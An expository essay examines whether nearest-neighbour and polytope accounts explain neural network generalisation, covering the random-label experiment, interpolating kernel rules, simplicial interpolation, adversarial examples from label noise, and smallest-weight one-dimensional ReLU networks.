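# Do nearest-neighbour and polytope accounts explain why neural networks generalise?

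## What is to be explained, and what do "neighbour", "interpolation" and "polytope" mean?

In machine learning, generalisation means correct prediction on examples that a model did not use in training. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training changes these numbers step by step until the function reproduces the labels of a set of examples, such as photographs marked "cat" or "truck". A good network also labels photographs outside that set correctly. Researchers still dispute why, because modern networks have enough parameters to memorise their training labels, which would not help them label new photographs.

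Some explanations of why neural networks generalise are geometric. An image made of a few thousand numbers is a point in a space with that many dimensions. In some accounts, a network labels a new point by combining the labels of nearby training points. In others, it divides the space into many flat-sided regions, called polytopes, and applies a simple linear rule inside each one.

### The random-label experiment

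A model's training error is the share of training examples it gets wrong, and its test error is the share of new examples it gets wrong. Classical learning theory bounds the gap between them using the model's capacity, which is roughly its ability to fit arbitrary labels. When that ability is limited, a good fit to the training data is probably not due to chance.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this reasoning in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing, and replaced every training label with a random one. They then trained standard networks on the relabelled data without changing the architecture, size or training settings. The results below come from runs without the usual aids to generalisation (cropping the images at random,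 or penalising large weights).

| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

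Inception, a network built for images, has about 33 parameters per training image. It fitted the random labels perfectly but did no better on the test images than guessing among ten classes. It also fitted the true labels perfectly, and then got 85.75% of the test images right. Any bound that covers every function this training procedure can reach must also cover the random-label network, whose training and test accuracy differ by about 90 percentage points. Such a bound is therefore too loose to be useful for the network trained on true labels. Parameter counts do not even rank the networks correctly; the largest of the four is one of the two worst.

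Random cropping and a penalty on large weights raised Inception's test accuracy to 89.05%, but this gain was small compared with how far accuracy already was above 10%. When the group corrupted only some of the labels, the networks still fitted every label, and test error rose steadily with the share of wrong ones. The networks were therefore learning from the remaining signal while also memorising the noise.

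Zhang and colleagues also proved that a small network can memorise a dataset. The proof uses ReLU units, the standard building block of the networks discussed here. A ReLU unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the amount by which the sum exceeds a threshold, or zero if it does not. Given *n* different examples of *d* numbers each, one can project them onto a line on which no two coincide, and give each example its own unit, with a threshold just below that example's position. The lowest example switches on one unit, the next switches on two, and so on up the line. One can therefore set the output weights in order, choosing each to correct the error left by the earlier ones. The whole network needs 2*n* + *d* weights. For CIFAR-10, cropped as in the experiment to 2,352 numbers per image, that is 102,352 weights, about a sixteenth of the number in Inception. Nobody would expect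 this network to generalise, since its output depends only on where an image falls along a largely arbitrary line.

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, reject the reply that training may reach only a small and simple part of what the architecture could express, because the random-label networks came out of the same training procedure. They add that the classical theorems remain true, but the theorems give a guarantee when capacity is small. Capacity here is not small, so they imply nothing about a network that nevertheless predicts well. Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, two of the experimenters, later concluded in their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) that a proof that training converges may give no insight into generalisation, since the optimisation succeeds on random labels too.

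### The nearest-neighbour rule

A much older method, the nearest-neighbour rule, memorises every label and still comes with a guarantee. It gives a new point the label of the closest training example. A common variant takes a majority vote among the *k* closest. Chen and Shah (2018), in *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction*, trace the idea to the *Book of Optics* by the eleventh-century scholar Alhazen, and its mathematical study to two technical reports by Fix and Hodges in 1951 and 1952.

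Sterkenburg and colleagues illustrate classification with mangoes, which a buyer judges by colour (from 0, dark green, to 1, dark brown) and softness (from 0, rock hard, to 1, mushy). Suppose the buyer has tasted three:

- mango U at (0, 0), green and hard: good
- mango V at (1, 0), brown and hard: bad
- mango W at (0, 1), green and mushy: bad

A new mango P lies at (0.4, 0.3). Its distance from U is 0.50, from V 0.67 and from W 0.81, so the rule copies U's label and predicts "good". It also predicts "good" for every other mango whose colour and softness are both below 0.5. These points form a square, which is the rule's decision region for "good", meaning the set of inputs it labels "good".

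The verdict on U seems to reflect a mistake or an odd taste. This is called label noise, where the same input can carry different labels on different occasions, or a wrong one. Noise limits how accurate any classifier can be. If η(*x*) is the probability that a mango at *x* is good, the best possible classifier picks the likelier label and errs there with probability *r*(*x*), the smaller of η(*x*) and 1 − η(*x*). The average of *r* over all mangoes is the Bayes risk, *R*\*. A method is consistent if its error approaches the Bayes risk as the training set grows.

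Cover and Hart (1967), in *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification*, showed that with unlimited data the nearest-neighbour rule errs at most twice as often as the best possible classifier. The argument is short. As examples accumulate, the nearest one moves arbitrarily close to the new point, so its label behaves like a second, independent draw with the same probability η(*x*). The rule errs when the two draws disagree, which happens with probability 2*r*(1 − *r*). Averaging over all points, and using the fact that the mean of a square is at least the square of the mean, gives

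limiting error ≤ 2*R*\*(1 − *R*\*) ≤ 2*R*\*.

If one label in ten is wrong everywhere in the input space, the best classifier errs 10% of the time and the nearest-neighbour rule 18%, so the nearest-neighbour rule is not consistent in general. A vote among the *k* nearest neighbours is consistent for every distribution of the data if *k* grows without limit but more slowly than the number of examples, a result that Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi, in *A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition*, credit to Charles Stone in 1977. However, the vote overrules some of the training labels, so it no longer fits them all.

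This bound is much of the reason why neighbours look promising as an explanation of neural networks. Its proof relies on nearby points having similar label probabilities and, as Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018) point out in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, never uses the gap between training and test error, which is where the capacity argument breaks down. But the bound applies only in the limit of infinite data, and Devroye and colleagues stress that no guarantee on the speed of convergence holds for all distributions. They also note that the limit is the same for a wide variety of distance measures. The bound therefore cannot distinguish a good distance from a bad one, although the choice matters a great deal with 50,000 images.

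Choosing a distance usually starts with choosing a feature space, the set of numbers that represents each example. These numbers can be the raw pixels or a network's internal activations, which are the outputs of its units, usually those just before the last layer. A kernel is a closely related tool, a function that scores the similarity of two inputs. A kernel method predicts with a weighted sum of the new point's similarities to the training examples, and it can find weights that reproduce every training label by solving one system of linear equations. Zhang and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 with a Gaussian kernel, under which similarity falls as distance grows. The test error was 46% on raw pixels and 17% when they first passed the images through a convolutional network with 32,000 random filters. Both versions fitted the training labels exactly, so the improvement came from the space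 in which the method measured similarity.

### What "interpolation" can mean

Much of the literature uses "interpolation" to mean that a model reproduces every training label exactly, including wrong ones, as Belkin and colleagues define it. In its older and more everyday sense, the word means predicting at a new point by taking a weighted average of the labels of the training examples around it. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) use a purely geometric definition in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*. They count a new point as interpolation if it lies in the convex hull of the training set, the smallest convex set that contains all the examples. They warn readers not to confuse this with zero training error.

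In the mango example, the hull of U, V and W is a triangle, and P is inside it because P = 0.3 U + 0.4 V + 0.3 W. Averaging the labels (1 for good, 0 for bad) with the same weights gives 0.3. This is below one half, so the averaging rule predicts "bad", whereas the nearest-neighbour rule predicted "good".

Mango Q is very brown and very soft, at (0.9, 0.8), which is outside the triangle. The formula 1 − colour − softness fits every label exactly, giving 1 at U and 0 at V and W. At Q it gives −0.7, which no average of zeros and ones could produce, so the formula fits the labels exactly without averaging them, and Q is outside the hull. A vote among all three mangoes averages the labels, even at Q, but it calls every mango bad and so fails to fit U's label. A buyer who has decided in advance that all mangoes are bad neither fits the labels nor averages them, yet P is still inside the hull when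 he judges it.

Balestriero and colleagues argue that in high dimensions test points almost never fall in the hull of the training data, and conclude that successful networks extrapolate. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replies that most test points do fall in the hull in the last hidden layer, and that closeness to the training data tracks accuracy better than hull membership does. But even if a test point falls in the hull, that alone doesn't show that the network averages the labels of the point's neighbours.

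### Two kinds of polytope

The triangle UVW is a data polytope, a flat-sided region whose corners are training examples. In *d* dimensions the simplest such region has *d* + 1 corners, and a set of them can tile the whole hull. Belkin and colleagues study a rule that averages the corner labels inside each tile, as in the calculation for P. Once the tiling is fixed, the training labels completely determine this rule. Belkin and colleagues assign the value one half outside the hull, where there are no tiles.

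Each ReLU unit is either on or off at a given input, and an activation region is a set of inputs that share the same on-off pattern across all units. Within a region, the network computes a single linear function plus a constant. For a network with one hidden layer and no thresholds, *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* (2025) writes this function as the input multiplied by W₂ diag(A) W₁, where W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices of the two layers and A is the pattern written as ones and zeros, so a unit that is off contributes nothing.

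A network with a single unit shows how much these regions can differ from the data polytopes. Suppose the network outputs 1 − 2·colour − 2·softness where that is positive and zero elsewhere. It fits all three mangoes. Its unit switches off at the line colour + softness = 0.5, which runs through the middle of the triangle and touches none of the mangoes. The two activation regions are the two sides of that line, and both extend far beyond the data. If an output above one half counts as "good", the boundary of the decision region for "good" is a different line, colour + softness = 0.25.

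With more layers, the cuts can bend. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) describes them as bent hyperplanes, because the cut made by a unit in a later layer is flat within each region made by the earlier layers and can change direction only at a border. Activation regions are always convex. The paper also distinguishes them from linear regions, on which the network computes one linear function even if different units are on in different parts of the region. For instance, two units can together compute 1 − colour − softness, with one on above the line colour + softness = 1 and the other on below it. This makes two activation regions but one linear region, though with typical weights the two counts are nearly the same.

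So "a simple rule inside each polytope" can mean two different things. The rule comes from the labels at the corners in a data polytope, but from the network's weights in an activation region, which may contain no training examples.

Both Inception networks in the random-label experiment fitted their labels exactly, and both divided the input space into activation regions. One classified about 86% of new images correctly and the other about 10%, so neither the exact fit nor the existence of regions can by itself account for the difference. Sterkenburg and colleagues complain that recent theory often relies on the word "simplicity" where earlier theory relied on a theorem, and "neighbour" and "polytope" could be misused in the same way. Do the nearest-neighbour and polytope accounts explain why a network generalises, or do they only describe the network?

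## Can a rule that fits wrong labels still predict well?

The nearest-neighbour rule fits noisy labels but makes extra errors as a result, and a vote among *k* neighbours can avoid those errors only by overruling some of the labels. Statisticians long assumed that every rule faced this trade-off. In their 2002 textbook, Györfi, Kohler, Krzyżak and Walk rejected one method because it might produce a function that "interpolates the data and hence is not a reasonable estimate", a line that Belkin and colleagues quote as typical of the field. But two of the four had already helped to prove in 1998 that a rule can reproduce every noisy label and still converge to the right answer.

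A rule can fit wrong labels and still predict well. Suppose a rule returns a training point's own label at that point and the vote among the *k* nearest neighbours everywhere else. This rule fits every training label, and because a new point almost never coincides exactly with a training point, it predicts new points as well as the vote does. It is harder to find a rule that does this with a single formula that applies everywhere. Belkin and colleagues analysed two such rules.

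### Averaging the corners of a simplex

One of them is the rule that averages the corner labels inside each tile of the hull. Its name, simplicial interpolation, comes from the tiles, which are simplices: triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three, and so on. The weights in the average, like the 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 of mango P, are the barycentric weights of the new point *x*, the only non-negative weights adding up to 1 that give *x* as a mixture of the corners. The rule estimates η(*x*), the probability of label 1, as

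η̂(*x*) = *w*₁*y*₁ + … + *w*_(*d*+1)*y*_(*d*+1),

where the *y*'s are the corner labels, and it predicts 1 if this exceeds one half. At a corner one weight is 1 and the others are 0, so the rule reproduces the training label. Neighbouring simplices agree on the face they share, which makes the estimate continuous across the hull. Nobody has to build the whole triangulation, which would take exponentially long in high dimension. A prediction needs only the one simplex that contains the new point, and a computer can find that fairly quickly.

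Suppose that the best prediction is 0 throughout a simplex, but noise has given one corner the label 1. The nearest-neighbour rule errs wherever that corner is the closest. In a regular simplex, where all edges have the same length, each corner is closest to an equal share of the volume, so the rule errs on 1/(*d* + 1) of it. (Belkin and colleagues print 1/*d*, but the simplex has *d* + 1 corners, so the share is slightly smaller.) Simplicial interpolation errs only where the mislabelled corner's weight is above one half. This region is a copy of the simplex at that corner with edges half as long, so it takes up 1/2^*d* of the volume.

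| Dimension | Nearest neighbour, one wrong corner | Simplicial, one wrong corner | Nearest neighbour, 10% of labels wrong | Simplicial, 10% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | errs on 33% | errs on 25% | 18% error | 16.6% error |
| 10 | errs on 9% | errs on 0.1% | 18% error | 10.8% error |

The last two columns give the error on new, equally noisy labels with unlimited data, when noise flips one label in ten everywhere. The best possible classifier then errs 10% of the time. Extra dimensions don't reduce nearest neighbour's error, because each wrong corner affects a smaller share of the simplex but more corners can be wrong. In ten dimensions, the simplex has eleven corners, each wrong with probability 0.1 and each covering one eleventh of the volume, so the rule still disagrees with the best classifier on 10% of points. Simplicial interpolation disagrees with the best classifier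 only where the wrong corners together have more than half the weight, which happens at about 1% of points.

The share of a simplex that receives one corner's odd label depends on the simplex's shape under the nearest-neighbour rule, but not under simplicial interpolation. In the mango triangle, which has its right angle at U, the nearest-neighbour rule spreads U's odd label over half the area. Simplicial interpolation spreads it over a quarter, as it would in any triangle.

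### A bound on the error

For the general case, Belkin and colleagues assume that the inputs are spread evenly over a convex region and that η is smooth, meaning that

|η(*x*) − η(*x*′)| ≤ *A*‖*x* − *x*′‖^α

for any two inputs. Here *A* limits how steeply the label probability can change, and α (at most 1) how abruptly. They assume the same of the variance of the labels, with constants *A*′ and α′. Let *M* be the probability that a new point falls outside the hull, *D* the diameter of the largest simplex, and *V* the average variance of a label around its expected value. Then the mean squared error of the estimate, E[(η̂ − η)²], is at most

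¼E[*M*] + *A*²E[*D*^(2α)] + (2/(*d*+2))*A*′E[*D*^α′] + (2/(*d*+2))*V*.

The terms have separate causes:

- ¼E[*M*] covers points outside the hull. The rule answers one half there, so its squared error is at most ¼. (If nearly all new points fall outside, the bound promises little more than one could get by always answering one half.)
- *A*²E[*D*^(2α)] arises because the corner labels describe the corners and not *x* itself. By smoothness each corner's probability differs from η(*x*) by at most *A* times *D*^α, and averaging cannot make the difference larger.
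- (2/(*d*+2))*V* is the noise that survives the averaging. Independent errors in the corner labels partly cancel, leaving *V* times the sum of the squared weights. For a random point in a simplex that sum averages 2/(*d* + 2), almost twice the 1/(*d* + 1) that equal weights would give.
- (2/(*d*+2))*A*′E[*D*^α′] is a correction, since labels at the corners may be noisier than labels at *x*.

With more data, the simplices shrink and the hull fills the region. If the region is a suitable polytope and the triangulation is the standard Delaunay triangulation, every term except the noise vanishes, and the limiting excess error is at most 2/(*d* + 2) times the label noise *V*. If one label in ten is wrong, *V* is 0.09, and the excess is at most 0.045 in two dimensions and 0.015 in ten. Nearest neighbour puts all its weight on one label, so its excess error is the full 0.09.

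Simplicial interpolation is therefore not consistent in any fixed dimension, but its excess error from noise shrinks as the dimension grows. For classification, the excess can shrink exponentially. If η(*x*) stays at least a fixed distance from one half, and a few regularity conditions hold, the limiting error is at most *R*\*(1 + *c*₁e^(−*c*₂*d*)), where *R*\* is the Bayes risk and the constants depend on that distance. Without this condition, Belkin and colleagues guarantee only that the excess is below √(8*V*/(*d* + 2)). This general bound is very loose. In the ten-dimensional case in the table, it is 24 percentage points, while the true excess is 0.8.

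All of this applies only once the data are dense enough to make every simplex small. The benefit of high dimension therefore requires an amount of data that grows exponentially with the dimension.

### Weights that become infinite

The other rule is consistent in every dimension. It averages the labels of the *k* nearest training points, but it weights a neighbour at distance *r* by *r*^(−δ), for some positive δ. As *x* approaches a training point that point's weight goes to infinity, so the average goes to its label. Belkin and colleagues call this a weighted and interpolated nearest-neighbour scheme. (They divide each distance by the distance to neighbour *k* + 1, but with power weights the division cancels out of the average.)

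With *k* = 3 and δ = ½, the rule gives mangoes U, V and W weights of 1.41, 1.22 and 1.11 at mango P. Only U is labelled "good", so the estimated probability of "good" is 1.41/3.75 = 0.38, and the rule predicts "bad". Within about 0.2 of U, U's weight exceeds the other two combined, so the rule predicts "good". The rule fits U's label but confines most of the label's effect to this region. With more data and a larger *k*, more correctly labelled neighbours lie close to U, and the region shrinks.

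Averaging removes noise only if no single neighbour dominates too often, and this limits δ. Among points scattered evenly in a ball of radius 1, the chance of one landing within distance *t* of the centre is *t*^*d*. The average squared weight is therefore

∫₀¹ *t*^(−2δ) · *d* · *t*^(*d*−1) d*t* = *d*/(*d* − 2δ),

which is finite only if δ < *d*/2. Steeper weights are safe in higher dimensions because so little of a ball's volume is near its centre. Under this condition the surviving noise falls roughly as 1/*k*. The other source of error is that the neighbours lie at a distance from *x*, and its contribution grows roughly as (*k*/*n*)^(2α/*d*). The two balance when *k* is about *n*^(2α/(2α+*d*)), and the mean squared error then falls as

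*n*^(−2α/(2α+*d*)).

No method can guarantee a faster rate for every η with smoothness α, so reproducing all the wrong labels does not make the guaranteed rate slower.

The first version of Belkin and colleagues' paper had a slower rate. *Does data interpolation contradict statistical optimality?* (Belkin, Rakhlin and Tsybakov, 2018) reached the optimal rate with a closely related rule, and this result prompted the tighter analysis. The related rule averages over all training points within a fixed distance *h* of *x*, however many there are, and *h* shrinks as the data grow. The result again requires δ < *d*/2, and the density of the inputs must stay between two positive limits wherever inputs can occur. The proof also covers smoother functions, whose slopes change gradually (up to smoothness 2 on the paper's scale), if the density is smooth as well.

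The Hilbert kernel rule has nothing to tune. It predicts with an average of all the training labels, weighting each in proportion to *r*^(−*d*), where *r* is the distance to that training point and *d* is the number of input dimensions. Devroye, Györfi and Krzyzak (1998), in *The Hilbert Kernel Regression Estimate*, proved that this average converges to the expected label whenever the inputs have a density and the labels are bounded. *Consistent Interpolating Ensembles via the Manifold-Hilbert Kernel* (2022) extends the result to curved spaces such as spheres. However, convergence is slow. Mitra and Sire (2021), in *Parameter-free Statistically Consistent Interpolation*, showed that the excess error at a point is close to the label variance there divided by ln *n*, in any dimension. This is because the squared weight of a training point averages about 1/(*n* ln *n*), so the squared weights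 of all *n* points sum to about 1/ln *n*. With a million examples, the excess error is still about 7% of the label variance, and halving it would take a trillion examples.

The 1998 convergence also holds only in a weak sense. For large *n*, a big error at a given point is unlikely, but the estimate there never settles permanently, because occasionally a new training point lands close enough to dominate the average.

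### Exact fit alone decides nothing

How well such a rule predicts depends heavily on how steep the weights are. Barzilai, Kornowski and Shamir (2025), in *Overfitting Regimes of Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators*, kept the Hilbert kernel's sum over all training points but let the exponent vary. Every version fits every label. As the data grow without limit:

- If δ = *d*, the rule converges to the best classifier.
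- If δ > *d*, a fixed number of nearest neighbours settles the prediction. Some harm from noise remains, but it is small when few labels are wrong.
- If δ < *d*, the rule can fail badly even with almost no wrong labels.

Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) proposed names for these outcomes in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*. Overfitting is benign if the error approaches the Bayes risk, tempered if the error levels off somewhat above it, as with nearest neighbour, and catastrophic if the predictions become useless. Barzilai and colleagues also call overfitting catastrophic if the error persists however little noise there is.

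When the exponent is below *d*, the rule fails because the number of training points at distance *r* grows as *r*^(*d*−1), and if the weights fall too slowly, the distant points together outweigh the nearby ones. Barzilai and colleagues simulated this on a line, where *d* = 1, with a tenth of the data in one cluster labelled −1 and the rest in another cluster labelled +1. With 2,000 training points and exponents below 1, the error quickly rose to 10% at every noise level they tried, because the rule gave the majority's label to the whole minority cluster. With exponents above 1, the error rose gradually and depended on the noise level.

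This is consistent with the optimal rates above, which need exponents below *d*/2, because the rules that achieve those rates ignore all points beyond the *k*-th neighbour or the distance *h*. Distant points therefore cannot outweigh the neighbours. The successful rules are all local, and they still average over many labels.

A kernel method that fits noisy labels exactly may lack this balance. Rakhlin and Zhai (2018), in *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon*, studied a kernel under which similarity decays exponentially with distance. Their method chooses the function that fits every label and is smallest by the kernel's own measure of size. In a fixed odd dimension, this method is not consistent, whatever decay rate is chosen. The guarantees for weighted neighbours therefore do not extend to all exact-fit methods, or even to all those that use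 distances.

### Misclassified points close to every input

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often invisibly, so that a network misclassifies it. Belkin and colleagues argue that fitting noisy labels exactly makes such examples unavoidable. They assume that the label at every input has some chance of being wrong, and that the classifier is consistent and fits its training labels exactly. They then prove that, for any small distance and any probability below 1, a large enough training set ensures with at least that probability that every input lies within that distance of a point where the classifier disagrees with the best possible one.

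The proof starts by covering the input space with finitely many small balls. With enough data, each ball receives many training points, and almost surely at least one of them has the wrong label. The classifier repeats that label because it fits the data exactly, so each ball contains a misclassified point. Because the classifier is also consistent, the total probability of misclassified points tends to zero as the data grows. A random new input is therefore almost always classified correctly, even though there is a misclassified point close to it.

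This matches the observation that random disturbances of an image seldom change a neural network's answer, while a deliberate search for a change that causes an error usually succeeds. In *Fitting Elephants*, Mitra (2021) illustrates the mechanism by applying the weighted rule to 50 points in the plane from two overlapping classes. Islands of misclassification appeared around the mislabelled points.

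But the theorem explains less than this match suggests, because the only errors its proof establishes are at the mislabelled training points. The patched vote described earlier also satisfies the theorem, although its errors are isolated points that an attacker could hit only by submitting a training example exactly. The rules with continuous estimates do have a region of error around each mislabelled point, but the theorem gives no size for it. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) strengthens the result in another respect, by proving that adversarial risk is large for every exact-fit classifier and every distribution on a bounded region, again provided there is label noise and enough data. Adversarial risk is the probability that a random input has a misclassified point within a given distance.

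The theorem requires enough data to put a mislabelled example near every input. This is a demanding condition, because even in ten dimensions, a grid with ten steps along each side has ten billion cells. The theorem also gives no guarantee when the labels are correct. If a network trained on correctly labelled, clearly separated classes still had adversarial examples, they would need another explanation.

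*A law of adversarial risk* cites earlier work showing that networks trained to resist such alterations, a method called adversarial training, do not memorise label noise. This fits the view that memorised noise is a cause of the weakness, since a more robust network should then memorise less of it. But the finding would also hold if adversarial training removed some other cause and, as a side effect, stopped the network from fitting every label exactly.

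### From the theorems to neural networks

These results overturn the textbook's objection by showing that a rule can reproduce every wrong label and still predict as well as any method can. They do not show that a trained network follows such a rule. The weighted rule is a formula chosen in advance, whereas a network gets its weights from step-by-step training, which the proofs do not cover.

Belkin and colleagues only conjecture a connection. Their evidence is a case with one input dimension, using the Laplace kernel that Rakhlin and Zhai also studied. As the kernel decays more slowly, the smallest function that fits the data approaches the fit with the least total squared slope, which joins neighbouring training points with straight lines, as simplicial interpolation does in one dimension. They have no such result for higher dimensions, and they acknowledge that nearest-neighbour and similar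 averaging methods rarely perform best in practice.

Mitra makes the fuller case in *Fitting Elephants*. A network of fixed size would eventually fail to fit a growing dataset, but engineers enlarge their networks as the data grow. Mitra argues that this makes networks effectively similar to methods with no fixed set of parameters, such as the weighted rule. Very wide networks are linked to kernel methods, some of which may become consistent in high dimension, and simplicial interpolation shows that a rule can approach the best possible error as the dimension grows. He concludes that suitable networks might also approach that error. He also argues that networks and the weighted rule share two weaknesses: both have adversarial examples, and both do poorly far from their training data, where the weighted rule levels off to a constant.

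A local rule must also predict well from the amount of data available. Mitra supposes that natural images, despite their thousands of pixels, vary in only about ten effective dimensions. With α = 1, he calculates that 90% accuracy takes about 10^(1+10/2), or a million, examples, which is now a common dataset size.

The estimate of a million examples depends heavily on the error measure and the assumed dimension. It uses the rate for mean squared error. Mitra's bound for classification error falls only as the square root of that rate, and the same steps then give 10¹² examples. That bound may be pessimistic, as the general one for simplicial interpolation was, but even then it cannot support the estimate of a million. With twenty effective dimensions instead of ten, even the rate for mean squared error gives 10¹¹ examples.

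Experimental evidence counts against the simplest version of the argument, in which closeness in pixels explains good prediction. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the exact-fit Gaussian kernel on raw pixels made about three times as many test errors as the small Inception network. Both methods could benefit if the images have a low effective dimension, so the difference must come from something else, perhaps a better measure of closeness inside the network. Mitra anticipates this objection and correctly notes that a method need not learn such a measure to be consistent as the data grow without limit, but this does not explain the accuracy of a network trained on 50,000 images.

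Mitra acknowledges that nobody yet knew whether any class of deep networks that fit their training data exactly is consistent for a broad range of functions in every dimension. He does not expect a fixed-size network to be local as the weighted rule is, and he calls the handcrafted architecture essential for good performance. He also mentions a rival explanation, that networks generalise because their weights stay small, and states that exact fit is neither necessary nor sufficient for generalisation.

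Later theorems about neural networks partly support the analogy. Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir (2023), in *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks*, proved for a simple noisy classification problem that the harm from fitting wrong labels is tempered in one dimension and becomes benign in high dimension. Simplicial interpolation shows the same pattern. But the harm can also be tempered when a rule doesn't use distance. Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets*, proved that it is tempered for deep networks with two-valued weights. They also cite a proof by Manoj and Srebro that it is tempered for the shortest computer program that reproduces all the labels, a program that need not compare a new input with any neighbour.

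So we can't tell which rule a network uses from the fact that it fits noisy labels and still predicts fairly well. To find out, we have to work out what a trained network computes and compare that with an average over training labels. Barzilai and colleagues cite two papers that did this for certain very wide networks and found that the networks behave approximately like the distance-weighted rules described here.

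## Which rule do trained networks follow in the cases that can be solved exactly?

Many networks fit the same training labels exactly, so an exact solution needs a way to choose one. Mathematicians have mostly done this in two ways. The first is to take the network with the smallest weights among those that fit, which is an idealised version of training with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. The second is to make the network infinitely wide, which turns training into a kernel method with a known formula.

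### One input and the smallest weights

*Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D is Nearest Neighbor Curvature* (Hanin, 2021) solves the smallest-weight problem for networks with one input, one output and one hidden ReLU layer of any width. The penalty covers the weights into and out of the hidden units, but not their thresholds or the network's additional straight-line term *ax* + *b*.

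Each hidden unit puts one bend in the function. A unit with incoming weight *w* and outgoing weight *v* changes the slope by |*wv*|, and its penalty is ½(*w*² + *v*²). This is never less than |*wv*|, and equals it when the two weights have the same size. One can always make them the same size, because doubling one and halving the other (and adjusting the threshold) leaves the function unchanged. The smallest penalty for a given function is therefore the total amount by which its slope changes, counting rises and falls alike. Earlier papers had established this, and Hanin worked out what it implies between two neighbouring training points:

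1. Sort the points by input and compute the slope of the line joining each consecutive pair, *s*ᵢ = (*y*ᵢ₊₁ − *y*ᵢ)/(*x*ᵢ₊₁ − *x*ᵢ).
2. At each point except the first and last, record the sign of *s*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ₋₁. A plus means that the data curve upwards there, and a minus that they curve downwards.
3. Before the second point and after the second-to-last, the function follows the joining line, extended to infinity.
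4. Between two points with different signs, or where either sign is zero, the function is the joining line.
5. Between two points that both have a plus, the function is convex. It lies on or below the joining line, and on or above the extensions of the joining lines on either side. For two minuses, turn the picture upside down.

The line segments joining the points (0,0), (1,0), (2,1), (3,3), (4,4) and (5,4) in order have slopes 0, 1, 2, 1 and 0, so the changes in slope at the four inner points have signs +, +, − and −.

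| Interval | Slope of joining line | Signs at its ends | Function | Value at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 | end interval | straight | 0 |
| 1 to 2 | 1 | + and + | convex | anywhere from 0 to 0.5 |
| 2 to 3 | 2 | + and − | straight | 2 |
| 3 to 4 | 1 | − and − | concave | anywhere from 3.5 to 4 |
| 4 to 5 | 0 | end interval | straight | 4 |

The penalty explains why the function must be straight on (2,3) but can take different shapes on (1,2). Any function through these points has an average slope of 0 on the first interval, 2 on the third and 0 on the last, so its slope must rise by at least 2 and then fall by at least 2, giving a penalty of at least 4. Connecting the points with straight lines gives a penalty of 4, from four bends of size 1. A function that stays at 0 until *x* = 1.5, climbs with slope 2 until *x* = 3.5 and then stays at 4 also passes through every point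 and has the same penalty, from two bends of size 2. A bend between 2 and 3 would make the slope exceed 2 somewhere, which would raise the penalty above 4.

This resembles a neighbour rule, because the limits on the function between two points depend only on those two points and the next point on each side. However, its value there need not be an average of the neighbours' labels. With the points (0,1), (1,0), (2,0) and (3,1), the recipe allows any value from −0.5 to 0 at *x* = 1.5, although no label is below 0.

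The recipe leads to an error bound. Suppose that the labels come without noise from a function whose slope never exceeds *L* in size, and that the *m* inputs are evenly spaced at 1/*m*, 2/*m*, …, 1. The network's slope never exceeds that of the steepest joining line, which is at most *L*. A new input is at most 1/*m* from the nearest training point. The true function and the network agree at that point and can each change by at most *L*/*m* between there and the new input, so the error is at most 2*L*/*m*. Given the same information, no method can improve this guarantee by more than a constant factor. The nearest-neighbour rule's error is at most *L*/*m* by the same argument, so the bound gives no reason to prefer the smallest-weight network to the nearest-neighbour rule.

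Hanin leaves open whether gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that trains networks, finds these functions, though he considers it plausible if the weight penalty shrinks to zero during training. He also cites an earlier analysis of training with random noise added to the labels at each step. The noise creates an implicit penalty, and the same set of functions minimises it.

### Noisy labels in one dimension

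In *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, Joshi, Vardi and Srebro (2023) studied what happens to such a network when the labels are noisy. They drew inputs at random between 0 and 1 and included the thresholds in the penalty. A bend at *x* then adds its change in slope times √(1 + *x*²) to the penalty, and only one of Hanin's functions has the smallest total. On the six points above, it is the one with two bends. A single bend of size 2 at 1.5 adds 3.61, while two bends of size 1 at 1 and 2 add 3.65.

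Preferring fewer bends can cause large errors when labels are noisy. Suppose that the true function is zero everywhere, and four neighbouring points have the noisy labels −1, +1, +1 and −1. Joining the points with straight lines would give +1 between the middle two. If the curvature has the opposite sign just before and just after this pair, the preferred network instead extends the two steep outer lines until they meet in a spike. The spike reaches 2 if the points are equally spaced, and 11 if the outer gaps are a tenth as long as the middle one.

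How much these spikes matter depends on the error measure. The flatter of the two outer lines limits a spike's height, so a high spike needs both outer gaps to be short. For random inputs, the chance that one gap is shorter than a small fraction *t* of the usual length is about *t*, and the chance that both are is about *t*². Since the height is about 1/*t*, spikes higher than *h* have a frequency of about 1/*h*², so spikes twice as high are a quarter as common. Under absolute error they count double, so each doubling of height adds half as much as the one before, and the total stays finite. Under squared error they count four times as much, so each doubling adds the same amount, and the total keeps growing as more data produce higher spikes.

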